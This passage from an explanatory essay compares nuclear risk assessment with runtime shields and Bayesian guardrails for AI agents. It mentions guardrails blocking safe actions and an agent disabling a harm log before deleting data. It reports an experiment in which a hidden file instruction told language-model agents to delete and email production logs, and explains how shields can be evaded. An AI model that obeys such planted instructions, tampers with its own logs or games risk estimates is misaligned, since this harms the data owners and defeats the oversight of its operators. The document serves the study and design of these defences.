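| Raju, with Fukushima as one | 6 | 2,541 | 1,200 to 6,900 |
| Ramana | 5 | about 3,000 | 1,300 to 9,200 |
| Rose and Sweeting | about 4 | 3,704 | 1,400 to 13,600 |

Part of the disagreement is about how to count meltdowns. Raju includes Saint-Laurent in 1969, where 50 kilograms of fuel melted, but leaves out accidents at experimental reactors. Raju counts the three Fukushima meltdowns separately because all three reactors contribute to the total operating time. But a single tsunami caused all three, so they aren't independent evidence.

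Rose and Sweeting note that the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no official list of nuclear accidents, so they relied on data from the *Guardian* newspaper and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* ranks accidents by their cost in dollars instead of their official severity rating, and finds more than three times as many events as studies that use the ratings alone.

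These choices affect whether the record is consistent with the NRC's working figure of 1 in 10,000, which the first three intervals exclude and the last includes. The American record alone is inconclusive. It contains one core melt at a large commercial plant, Three Mile Island, in roughly 4,000 reactor-years by 2012. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one such accident in that time would have been about a third.

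The manufacturers' figures fall far outside every interval. Raju calculates that the record rules out a rate of 1 in 10 million with near certainty, and finds that this holds even if safety improved exponentially over time. But his simplest calculation assumes that all reactors share one accident rate, and the new designs differ from the ones that melted. An AP1000 could be a thousand times safer than the historical average, as its estimate implies. Operating experience won't confirm this soon, because if 400 of them ran continuously at that estimated rate, the expected wait for one accident would be about 5,000 years.

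### Fukushima as a common-cause failure

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the outside power supply to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The three reactors then running shut down automatically and the diesel generators started, so the first protections worked. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded most of the generators, along with switchboards and batteries. The three reactors lost their cooling and their cores melted.

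Raju uses the generators to show how badly a calculation can go wrong if it assumes independence. The plant had 13. If each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, the chance that exactly 12 would fail is

13 × 0.1¹² × 0.9 ≈ 0.00000000001,

or about 1 in 85 billion. The tsunami disabled 12 of them at once.

If a wave high enough to do this arrives once in 1,000 years, the annual chance of losing 12 generators becomes about 0.001, or 85 million times the first figure. As with the billing agent's two layers, the shared cause accounts for nearly all of the total, so moving some generators and switchboards to higher ground would help far more than making them more reliable. The generator that survived was cooled by air rather than seawater and stood in a separate building further uphill. It kept the plant's two other fuelled reactors from melting.

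Raju calls his first calculation naive, and competent analysts do include common causes, but they need to know how often those causes occur. The operator could not have used a beta factor estimated from ordinary generator breakdowns to estimate the risk from tsunamis. Routine test failures of a shield around an AI agent may be an equally poor guide to what happens when an attacker steals an administrator's password.

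### The chance that the argument is wrong

A very small estimate has another weakness, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out in general terms. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster really gives its probability if the calculation is sound. The theory, the model or the arithmetic may be wrong. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

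P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A).

Here P(X|A) is the figure in the expert's report. P(¬A) is the chance that the argument is flawed, and P(X|¬A) is the probability of disaster if it is.

Take the AP1000's claimed core damage frequency of about 0.0000005 a year. Suppose we are 99% sure of the assessment and would otherwise fall back on Raju's historical rate of about 0.0005. The result is

0.0000005 × 0.99 + 0.0005 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0000055,

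which is 11 times the claimed rate. Halving the claimed rate through better engineering would lower this total by less than 5%. To keep the second term below a tenth of the first, we would need to be about 99.99% sure that the assessment was sound.

Ord and colleagues use the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. Some people feared it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the argument behind that figure has a one in a million chance of being wrong, and the chance of disaster would then be one in a billion, the total probability is 10⁻¹⁵. That is still tiny, but it is ten trillion trillion times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

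A disaster may still be unlikely. Its overall probability depends on P(X|¬A), the probability of a disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which may be very small and is often a guess. Reactors have a historical accident rate that can inform the estimate, but an operator estimating the chance that an AI agent will cause a catastrophe has no comparable record. This makes it hard to estimate both the chance that the argument is flawed and the risk if it is.

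### Accidents without a simple chain of failures

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Their parts interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee and are so tightly coupled that trouble spreads before operators understand it. His main example was Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck open. This was a minor fault, but an indicator light showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, and operators took this to mean that it was shut. An analyst could add that sequence to an event tree afterwards, but Perrow thought there would always be others that nobody had foreseen.

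Perrow's theory doesn't predict how often "normal" accidents will happen, which limits its use to a regulator. Large American plants have had no core melt since 1979. This suggests that training, better instruments and shared experience can make such accidents much rarer, though it doesn't refute his theory.

The engineer Nancy Leveson objected in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) on different grounds: an accident can happen even when every component does what its designers specified, because the specifications don't fit together. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander, probably because its software treated the jolt of the unfolding legs as a landing and switched off the engines too early. The sensors and software did roughly what they were supposed to do, so a calculation that multiplies component failure rates would leave out this kind of accident.

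The billing agent could cause this kind of loss. Suppose it is allowed to move customer records into a temporary folder, and a nightly clean-up script is allowed to empty that folder. A shield that checks each action separately will approve both, and the records will be lost. Leveson's alternative treats safety as a control problem. Engineers look for the conditions in which a permitted action becomes dangerous, then write rules to prevent those conditions. They may well find the folder problem this way, but the method doesn't produce a frequency to compare with a risk budget.

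The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in "The Problem of Redundancy Problem" (2004) that backups can increase risk by introducing new common faults, encouraging people to leave the work to someone else, and tempting an organisation to take more risks because it feels protected. Chambers and Pearson found a problem similar to the second at fuel sites, where two operators checked the same tank. Sagan was writing about guards at nuclear sites. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a thief's accomplice and one accomplice is enough, a force of 100 has almost a 10% chance of including one.

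Hardware backups can also do harm. In 1966, some of the fuel in the experimental Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan melted after a metal plate that engineers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant. Similarly, an extra AI monitor that needs its own administrator password may catch more bad actions, but it also gives an attacker another way in.

### Risk-informed regulation

The NRC responds to doubts about its risk estimates by saying that it doesn't license reactors based on the totals. Its 1986 policy states that the safety goals are not meant to be the sole basis for a licensing decision. In 1990 the commissioners noted that a sample of plants appeared to do better than the health goals required, but they judged the uncertainties too large to turn numerical targets into licensing requirements. The agency calls its approach "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based". Plants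 must have a containment, backup cooling and safety margins even if their estimated risk is low, and engineers use the risk assessment to find weak points.

One such weak point was the loss of all alternating-current power. Assessments had identified it as a leading route to core damage, and in 1988 the NRC required plants to be able to withstand it for a set time, usually four or eight hours. It did lead to core damage at Fukushima, where the damaged reactors went without outside power for more than a week, much longer than the NRC's rule covered.

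This answers Ord and colleagues well, because a ranking can be useful even when the total is wrong by a factor of ten. It only partly answers Perrow and Leveson, because an accident sequence missing from the total is also missing from the ranking. The fixed requirements have to protect against such sequences.

Recent changes in the United States give risk estimates more weight. In May 2025 an executive order required a "wholesale revision" of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) rules. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, describes one result, a voluntary licensing route called Part 53, which the commissioners affirmed in March 2026. Part 53 makes probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) central to classifying safety equipment and planning for emergencies, and applicants propose their own risk measures and targets. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports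 that the NRC also changed an earlier proposal on health objectives.

In July 2026, the NRC proposed a further package that would offer risk-informed alternatives to long-standing fixed requirements for other reactors. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the agency hopes to finish it around the end of the year or in early 2027. Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026) describe another July proposal, to stop requiring radiation doses to be "as low as reasonably achievable", but it concerns radiation exposure, not accident frequency.

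The NRC is also narrowing the role of the advisory committee that drafted the first safety goals. Under a rule published in November 2026, the committee would concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues and lose its regular reviews of the agency's safety research, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections. If calculations replace fixed requirements, outside reviewers become more important, because they may notice an accident sequence that the applicant's analysts overlooked.

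Ziosi and colleagues cite two 2025 proposals for AI that adapt risk assessment methods from nuclear power and aviation. The risk-informed version is easier to defend for AI agents, because their accident rates are much less certain than those of reactors. Under it, the company with the billing agent would keep the live database password from the agent even if the estimated risk were well under budget, and would use the estimate to decide which safeguard to improve next.

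## Shields in control engineering and reinforcement learning

A reactor's protection system can respond to danger only by shutting the reactor down. For many other machines, engineers want a shield that intervenes only when necessary and otherwise lets the work continue, so they have to decide exactly when it should intervene.

### The Simplex architecture

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described Simplex, a design for safely using software that nobody can fully verify. It has two controllers, one that performs well but is so complex that it may contain errors, and another that is simple enough for engineers to trust. A monitor lets the complex controller run the machine and switches to the simple one before recovery becomes impossible. Crenshaw (2008), a doctoral thesis from Sha's university, presents Simplex as a general way to combine two algorithms and get the safety of one with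 the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose a company has a fast program that it can't verify and a slow one that it has proved correct. It runs the fast one, allows it only to rearrange the items, and checks in a single pass that the output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program does.

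Sorting is unusually easy to check, but a monitor often cannot tell whether a steering command is right, so Simplex checks only whether the machine could still recover after obeying it. Suppose a car approaches a wall at 20 metres a second, and its trusted brake slows it by 5 metres a second every second. The car needs 40 metres to stop, plus 10 if the brake takes half a second to engage. The monitor therefore has to take over at least 50 metres from the wall, before anything has visibly gone wrong.

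Aircraft use the same principle. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747, which had been in use for over 25 years when Sha wrote. The first controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions the second can handle. Aviation engineers call this kind of protection *runtime assurance*. Another example is the F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, in which the pilot is the unverified controller. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to the subject, cites a video of the system saving an F-16.

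The guarantee depends on the simple controller. Faults in the complex software must not corrupt it, and it must run in time and work despite the faults that engineers planned for. An AI agent's operator can partly meet the first condition by running the shield on a separate machine. Finding a simple controller is harder. The 777's secondary controller can keep flying the aircraft, but nobody has a simple, trusted program that can take over a software maintenance job halfway through. An agent's backup is usually to stop, undo its last step or call a person.

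Most runtime filters for vehicles check for immediate dangers such as a collision. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also checks whether a high-level command would leave the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. An agent's shield also needs to check for more than immediate dangers, because the step that makes a task unrecoverable may look harmless when it happens.

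### Computing a shield from a rule

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute when a shield must act. The method is for agents that use reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from rewards. An engineer supplies a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment, and a program works out which actions to permit.

The engineer writes the rule in *temporal logic*, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "next". For instance, G(level > 0) means that the level in a tank is always above zero. A program translates the rule into an *automaton*, which reads events one at a time and tracks whether the rule still holds. If the rule is that a robot may not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps, the automaton counts the steps and enters an error state on the third.

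The model of the environment, or *abstraction*, lists the possible results of each action but not their probabilities. The program combines this model with the automaton to make a two-player game. One player chooses the agent's actions, and the other chooses among the possible results and tries to force an error. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the first player can avoid an error forever, however the second plays. The shield permits an action only if every possible result stays inside that region.

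For example, suppose a robot on a grid of nine cells must never enter a pit. Ice on the grid slopes towards the pit, so a robot standing on the ice may slide in no matter what it tries to do.

| Row | Column A | Column B | Column C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | floor | floor | pit |
| 2 | floor | floor | ice |
| 1 | floor | floor | floor |

The program works backwards from the pit, C3. It marks the pit as lost, then marks any cell from which every action could lead to a lost cell. This adds the ice at C2. Each of the remaining seven cells has at least one action that avoids both, so these cells form the winning region. The shield blocks three moves out of it: east from B3 into the pit, and east from B2 or north from C1 onto the ice. A filter that blocked only moves straight into the pit would have let the robot onto the ice, where no action could guarantee its safety.

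A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or correct its choice afterwards. At B2, the first kind of shield would list north, south and west. The second would let the robot pick east and then replace that with a safe move. The robot can also submit a ranked list of moves, from which the shield takes the first safe one. Listing every safe action is impractical if a language model can write any command, so shields for such agents generally check a command after the model has proposed it.

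An agent trained behind a correcting shield may never learn to avoid the actions that the shield replaces. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield running after training, because without it the agent could carry out dangerous actions that the shield had always replaced before they caused harm.

They tested the method in four kinds of simulation. In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions while avoiding walls and either bombs or a moving opponent. Computing each shield took two seconds or less. Only the unshielded robots had negative scores, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. A simulated car with a shield never hit a wall, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the run. In the Atari game Seaquest, a shielded submarine obeyed two rules about when to surface and performed no worse than an unshielded one.

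The fourth test involved a 100-litre water tank whose valve had to keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield blocked any command to open the valve when the level was above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. The program derived this limit, which the engineers had never written down, from the rule and the model.

### Permitting small risks

This kind of shield does not account for how likely each result is. It would block a move even if the ice carried the robot into the pit only once in a million times. In many settings, every available action carries some risk, so an absolute rule would leave the agent with no permitted actions.

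Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available. Let val(a) be the lowest achievable probability of breaking the rule after taking action a, and let optval be the smallest such value among the available actions. The shield permits a if

δ × val(a) ≤ optval

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 it permits only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it blocks nothing.

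Suppose three actions have risks of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, and δ is 0.5. The shield permits risks of up to 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04, so it allows the first two actions and blocks the third. The shield always permits the safest action, but it sets no absolute limit on risk. If the safest action had a risk of 0.3, the same shield would permit risks of up to 0.6.

The ratio also causes a problem when an AI agent can always halt at no risk. In that case optval is zero, so the inequality blocks every action with any risk unless δ is also zero. Allowing a fixed amount of risk above that of the safest option would avoid this problem.

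Jansen and colleagues tested their shield, which looked ten steps ahead, on the arcade game Pac-Man. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. In larger mazes, it raised the share from 4% to 40% with two ghosts and from 1% to 7% with three. With four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, though it scored much higher with it. Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded when there were three or four ghosts.

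The shield could also loosen when the agent stopped making progress and tighten once progress resumed. This is reasonable in Pac-Man, but a language-model agent with such a shield could gain extra permissions just by getting stuck.

A shield of this type doesn't enforce a risk budget. val(a) is calculated as if the agent will make the safest choices afterwards, and Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices may break the rule with high probability. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, give an example that amounts to a three-step task. The first two steps each offer a safe action and a shortcut with a 10% chance of disaster. The third carries a 10% chance whatever the agent does. A 20% budget allows one shortcut, for a total risk of 1 − 0.9² = 19%, but not two, which would bring the total to 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. With δ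 = 0.5, the shield permits both, because each is acceptable when considered on its own. To stay within the budget, the shield would have to keep track of whether the agent had taken the first shortcut.

Heck and colleagues prove that, for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are settings in which no shield, even one with a perfect memory, can enforce the limit without sometimes blocking an agent that already meets it. Their proof uses a case like this one. A fair coin sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with one safe action and one that always causes harm, and the budget allows a 50% chance of harm. An agent that would choose the harmful action in just one of the rooms is within budget, but an agent that would choose it in both is certain to cause harm. The shield observes only the room that the agent enters, so it can't tell these agents apart. If it permits the harmful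 action in both rooms, an agent that would always choose it exceeds the budget. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with an agent that was already within budget.

The designer therefore has to choose between being too strict and allowing too much risk. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about situations it hasn't observed. It keeps to the budget, but in the experiments by Heck and colleagues it permitted no more than a shield that tolerates no avoidable risk. An optimistic shield adds up the risk the agent has taken so far and steps in when the budget runs out. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but the total risk across all the ways a task might go can exceed the budget.

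A compromise is to start with a strict shield and add exceptions based on past runs, checking the total risk each time. Granting exceptions during a run can be unsafe. In the coin example, the shield would grant one in whichever room the agent entered, so harm would be certain even though each decision looked safe. A person who approves an agent's requests one at a time during a task can make the same mistake.

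### A certificate for agents that use tools

These methods require a model of the environment. Nobody has a model of a company's software comparable to the one engineers have of a water tank, but operators have logs of what their agents did and what happened next. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, use such logs to compute a shield and an upper bound on the probability of irreversible harm during a task.

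An engineer first reduces the agent's situation to a few true-or-false facts, such as whether it has write permission or is in a protected folder. The engineer also lists the types of tool call and what could follow each one. One call, "halt", is always available and hands control to a person.

The logs show how often each result followed each call. Because these frequencies come from a limited sample, the method puts a margin around them:

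β = √((2/n) × ln((2ᵏ − 2) × R / q))

n is the number of observations used, k is the number of possible results, R is the number of combinations of situation and call, and q is the accepted chance that any margin is wrong. The calculation may move up to β/2 of probability from good results to bad ones. With 4,000 observations, two possible results, 96 combinations and q = 0.05, β/2 is about 0.032. If a combination has too few observations, the calculation allows any probabilities for the listed results, including a probability of 1 for harm.

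The program then works backwards through the task, assuming the most dangerous permitted call at every step and the worst probabilities within the margins. If the resulting risk is over budget, the program forbids calls until the risk is within budget. The bound holds for any agent whose actions pass through the shield, so an operator can install a new language model without repeating the calculation.

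Baheri and Wei tested this in a simulated file system with a budget of 0.05 for each task, which could involve up to ten tool calls. Their 4,000 logged episodes came from a scripted agent that never took a route to harm. They compared their shield with four others built from the same logs, using an adversary that tried to cause harm through the calls each shield permitted.

| Method | Certified risk | Harm with an adversary | Combinations forbidden |
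|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the logged frequencies as exact | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Certify only the agent that made the logs | 0 for that agent | 100% | 0% |
| Forbid anything logged fewer than 10 times | none given | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0 | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's method | 0 | 0% | 4.2% |

The shield that treated the logs as exact failed because the logs contained no examples of the dangerous calls. With no attempts and no harms recorded, it set the probability of harm to zero and blocked nothing, so the adversary caused harm in all 200 repetitions. Baheri and Wei's method treated that probability as unknown and blocked the calls that could lead to a listed harm.

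They then tested seven agents with their shield for 150 episodes each. One was the scripted agent, and the other six were versions of Qwen2.5, a family of small open-weight language models. In about 30% of episodes, the first file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the shield, the proportion of harmful episodes ranged from 0% to 84.7%, depending on the agent. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes ended in harm. For any one agent, zero harmful episodes out of 150 rules out a rate above about 2% with 95% confidence.

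The largest model, with its random variation turned off, received the hidden instruction in 39 episodes. Without the shield, the attack succeeded in 31 of them. The shield blocked all 39 attempted deletions and nothing else, or 6.5 blocked proposals per 100 executed calls. The model completed its task in 55.3% of episodes both with and without the shield.

A smaller model completed 38.7% of its tasks with the shield and 3.3% without it. This model tended to change file permissions before getting confirmation. When the shield blocked that call and prompted it to try again, the model often went back to get the confirmation. The smallest model, also with random variation off, made the forbidden call first every time. It never completed the task, and every episode ended in a safe halt.

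These results are encouraging, but the setting was easy. Baheri and Wei designed the simulation themselves and used a single scripted attack against models far weaker than the best available. The models' weakness matters less than it may seem, because the certificate already assumes the most harmful permitted behaviour. A stronger model would be more dangerous mainly if it found an action the engineer hadn't listed.

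The budget of 5% risk per task was loose. The billing agent described earlier takes 2,000 actions a day. At ten calls per task, that is 200 tasks, and using the full budget on each would cause ten harmful losses a day. The shield in the simulation kept risk far below the budget, apparently because forbidding about four combinations removed every listed route to harm.

### The assumptions on an open network

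All these guarantees depend on a correct model. In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, the shield's player wins automatically if the environment does something that the abstraction ruled out, so the shield has to work only in environments that match the model. Baheri and Wei's certificate is also void if the list of possible results is incomplete. Their method can catch a hazard that is missing from the logs, but only if an engineer has listed it as a possible result.

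Engineers can easily fail to list a hazard. For the billing agent, they might list two results for running the test suite, pass and fail. If an attacker edits a test so that it also emails customer records to a stranger, the logs will still show passes and fails. The certificate will show a low risk because "customer data leaves the company" isn't on the list.

Adding that result would make the certificate accurate but very restrictive. Even after 4,000 harmless test runs, the margin would allow about a 3% chance of a leak per run, so two runs would exceed the 5% budget. To permit ten runs in a task, the company would need roughly 180,000 logged harmless runs. On an open network, where any website or person may send back almost anything, nobody could complete the list. The Bayesian guardrail is an attempt to bound harm without a known model.

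The model also has to stay correct. Baheri and Wei assume that the same call in the same situation has the same chance of each result, regardless of which agent makes it or what happened earlier. This is reasonable for a file system, but an attacker who learns what the shield permits can change tactics, which makes the past frequency of each result a poor guide to the future.

They test part of this assumption by checking whether earlier events still affect what happens next once the listed facts are known. When they deleted the fact that records confirmation, the test detected the problem in four of the seven combinations it could examine. With all the facts included, it detected no problem. The largest difference it measured was 0.08, which could easily have been chance. If a difference of that size were real, it could raise the risk bound for a ten-call task by as much as 10 × 0.08 / 2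 = 0.4, which is eight times the budget. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that the certificate holds.

The second assumption is that a safe action is always available. In the simulated file system, halting is always safe. On an open network, halting doesn't recall an email or stop a program the agent has started on another machine. Halting can also leave a job half done, as when the billing agent is moving records between two databases.

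The game method can handle this if the engineer models interruption the way the grid example models ice. The shield would then block a move unless the agent could always finish or undo it. A method that assumes halting is safe would let the agent begin, and would also let an attacker stop the agent's work at will. In Baheri and Wei's experiment, four refusals in a row ended the episode, so an instruction that made a model keep proposing forbidden calls would be enough to halt it. This might be a nuisance for the billing agent, but it could be an emergency for an agent that keeps a hospital's network running.

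The third assumption is that the shield can detect the hazard. In the Seaquest test, the learning agent received only the images on the screen, but the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator. Qi and colleagues note that real-world agents commonly lack direct access to the full state of their environment, and a shield that relies on the same tools as the agent will lack the same information.

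The file-system test had a separate tool for deleting, so the shield could recognise every deletion by the tool's name. An agent with a general command line could delete files through a script instead. The shield would have to predict the script's effects, and no program can do that for every possible script. Leaks are also hard to detect. A shield can block an email that attaches the customer table, but it may miss one that includes a few customers' details in an ordinary progress report.

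Scope restriction can bring all three assumptions closer to the truth. The company could replace the billing agent's command line with separate tools for reading, writing and deleting, and make every deletion reversible for a week. It could also run the test suite on a machine with no network connection and no customer data, so that the edited test could not send customer records anywhere. Engineers could list most of what each tool might do, and the shield could recognise a dangerous call by its name. However, the agent would be less useful, since it could no longer look up an error message online or install a tool that nobody had anticipated.

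## Estimating harm action by action with a Bayesian guardrail or a reserve budget

A shield needs a correct model of its environment, which nobody has for an open network. The Bayesian guardrail is a shield that instead works with many possible models at once. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, call each model a theory. A theory gives probabilities for what the system might observe and for harm from a proposed action. The guardrail weighs the theories by how well they fit the data and picks one that is cautious but still plausible. If that theory gives a probability of harm above a threshold C, the guardrail blocks the action. Probabilistic shields use similar limits, but they must know the true probabilities.

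### Why the average can mislead

Each theory starts with a *prior* weight, which reflects how plausible it is before any data arrive. After each observation, the system multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory assigned to that observation, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. The results are the theories' *posterior* weights.

Suppose the billing agent wants to run a clean-up script. Under one theory, with a weight of 0.9, the script removes only temporary files and the chance of harm is 0.001. Under another, with a weight of 0.1, the script sometimes deletes live records and the chance of harm is 0.3. The average is

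0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 ≈ 0.031,

so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 would permit the action. If the second theory is true, the real risk is six times the threshold.

The cautious rule multiplies each theory's weight by its estimated probability of harm and picks the theory with the largest product. The products here are 0.0009 and 0.03, so it picks the second theory. It then compares that theory's estimate, 0.3, with the threshold and rejects the action. Bengio and colleagues compare this to consulting a committee in which one unknown member is right. A vote could overrule that member, so it is safer to follow the most worried member whose view is still credible.

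The rule comes with a guarantee if the data are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), like repeated rolls of the same die. With enough such data, the true theory τ* ends up with the largest weight. Write P(τ) for a theory's posterior weight, h(τ) for the harm it predicts and τ̃ for the theory that the rule picks. Then

P(τ̃) × h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ*) × h(τ*) and P(τ̃) ≤ P(τ*), so h(τ̃) ≥ h(τ*).

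The estimate is therefore at least as high as the true risk. However, the proof doesn't show how much data this requires, and the rule can fail with less. Suppose a theory with a weight of 0.99 puts the chance of harm at 0.02, and a theory with a weight of 0.01 puts it at 1. Multiplying each weight by its chance of harm gives 0.0198 and 0.01, so the rule picks the first theory and permits the action.

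### A shortlist for changing data

An agent's observations are not i.i.d., because its own choices affect what it observes next. For this case, the guardrail ranks the theories by weight and makes a shortlist. A theory qualifies if

its weight ≥ α × (its weight + the weights of all theories ranked above it),

where α is between 0 and 1. The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm on the shortlist. In the last example, the theory that makes harm certain qualifies if α is 0.01 or less, and the guardrail then blocks the action.

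The guarantee now holds from the start. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never below the true risk for any action. The proof uses the fact that the true theory's weight has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior value.

This protection can make the guardrail too cautious. If the true theory starts with a weight of 1 in 1,000 and the operator wants 95% confidence, α must be below 0.00005. The shortlist will then include some very unlikely theories, and the guardrail will block an action if even one of them predicts disaster.

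### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a *bandit*, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Each of the ten options had a known string of ten zeros and ones. An option's average payoff was the number of positions where its string and a hidden string both had a one, and each payoff varied randomly around that average. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden strings served as a theory.

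The agent favoured options with high expected payoffs, but a payoff above a set level made the bandit explode and ended the episode, so the agent's goal conflicted with safety. Episodes also ended after 25 choices or if the guardrail blocked every option. The results cover 10,000 episodes, with several values of C.

| How the guardrail estimated harm | Result |
|---|---|
| From the true theory, which a real system would not know | Almost no explosions at low C, many at C = 0.1 |
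| Average over all theories | No explosions at low C, frequent ones at higher C |
| Shortlist with α near 1 | Few options blocked and frequent explosions |
| Shortlist with middling α | Similar to the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Shortlist with α near 0 | Almost every option blocked, few explosions, little reward |
| Theory with the largest product | Similar to the shortlist with low α |

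The cautious rules were therefore not clearly better than the average. They could prevent explosions, but mostly by preventing the agent from doing anything.

The researchers also checked how often the shortlist underestimated harm, using an agent that chose at random and ignored explosions. With a large α, the estimates were too high more often than the theory guaranteed, but these overestimates came mainly from safer options. For options with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. Guardrail tests should therefore report errors on dangerous actions separately, because a good overall rate can hide them.

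### What the guarantee requires

The true theory must have some prior weight. Suppose a system considers only two theories about a fair coin, that it lands heads 70% of the time or that it lands tails 70% of the time. Given enough tosses, the system becomes almost certain of one theory, then of the other, and keeps switching forever. With i.i.d. data, the theory closest to the truth can sometimes stand in for it. But that theory may still be wrong about rare harms, since rare events have little effect on how well a theory fits the data overall.

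Computing the weights is also hard. A program can check all 1,024 theories of the bandit, but it can't list every theory of a company's network and the people who use it. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate the weights and to search for cautious theories. They also want bounds that need only partial theories, much as a person can imagine how a plan might go wrong without a theory of the whole world. Any approximation will have errors, and they warn that an agent could learn to find actions for which the risk estimate is wrong.

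Overcaution is another open problem. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. A human mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might help, but *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues that no algorithm can block every dangerous program and also permit every safe one. A Bayesian guardrail is subject to the same limit. It is designed to bound how often it permits dangerous actions, and it blocks some safe ones as a result.

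Tampering causes a more specific problem when the system learns about harm from an automatic log. Suppose one theory predicts whether harm has happened, and another predicts whether the log will record harm. Both fit the data equally well while the log works. If an agent disables the log and then deletes the customer table, the log shows no harm, so the wrong theory now fits the data better. A small enough α will very probably keep both theories on the shortlist until the log first fails. If the theory about real harm also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. After a successful attempt, the guardrail's estimates may no longer be reliable.

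### Deciding what counts as harm

The guardrail doesn't need a hand-written safety rule, but it does need data that contain information about harm. Bengio and colleagues leave how to produce such data to future work. This is a large gap, because the same command can be harmful in one case and not in another. If the billing agent deletes a customer's record by mistake, that is harmful, but if the customer asked for the deletion, keeping the record may be the harmful choice.

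One suggestion is to describe harm in ordinary language and let the system keep several weighted interpretations of the description. This avoids committing too early to the wrong meaning. It also makes a cautious guardrail stricter, because a single plausible interpretation under which an action is harmful may be enough to block it.

Blocking can also do harm. In *Insuring Every Action*, Chen (2026) simulated a customer-service agent and counted wrongly refused refunds as losses. Otherwise, a control that blocked everything would have looked best. In *Admissibility Alignment*, Duffey (2026) makes the related objection that guardrails that only predict still leave someone to decide how many useful actions to give up to avoid a rare catastrophe, which is a value judgement. Better predictions show the consequences of each threshold but don't remove that choice. Similarly, the FAA chose its casualty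 caps for rockets rather than deriving them from the physics of debris.

### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop these ideas into a system called Scientist AI. At the launch, TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported his view that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. A weaker guardrail might not foresee the consequences of the agent's plan. But a guardrail as capable as the agent could itself be dangerous if it had its own goals.

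Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to show that a powerful predictor is unlikely to develop such goals. In their design, software separates "someone claimed X" from "X is true" before training, so the Predictor learns to explain what people write, including their goals, instead of imitating it. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. Separate code that people can audit takes any actions, and the Predictor checks them.

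A Predictor could cause serious harm while its own guardrail was active only if it underestimated danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns are rare among all possible Predictors, and training does not directly favour them. Under the stated assumptions, training is therefore unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor.

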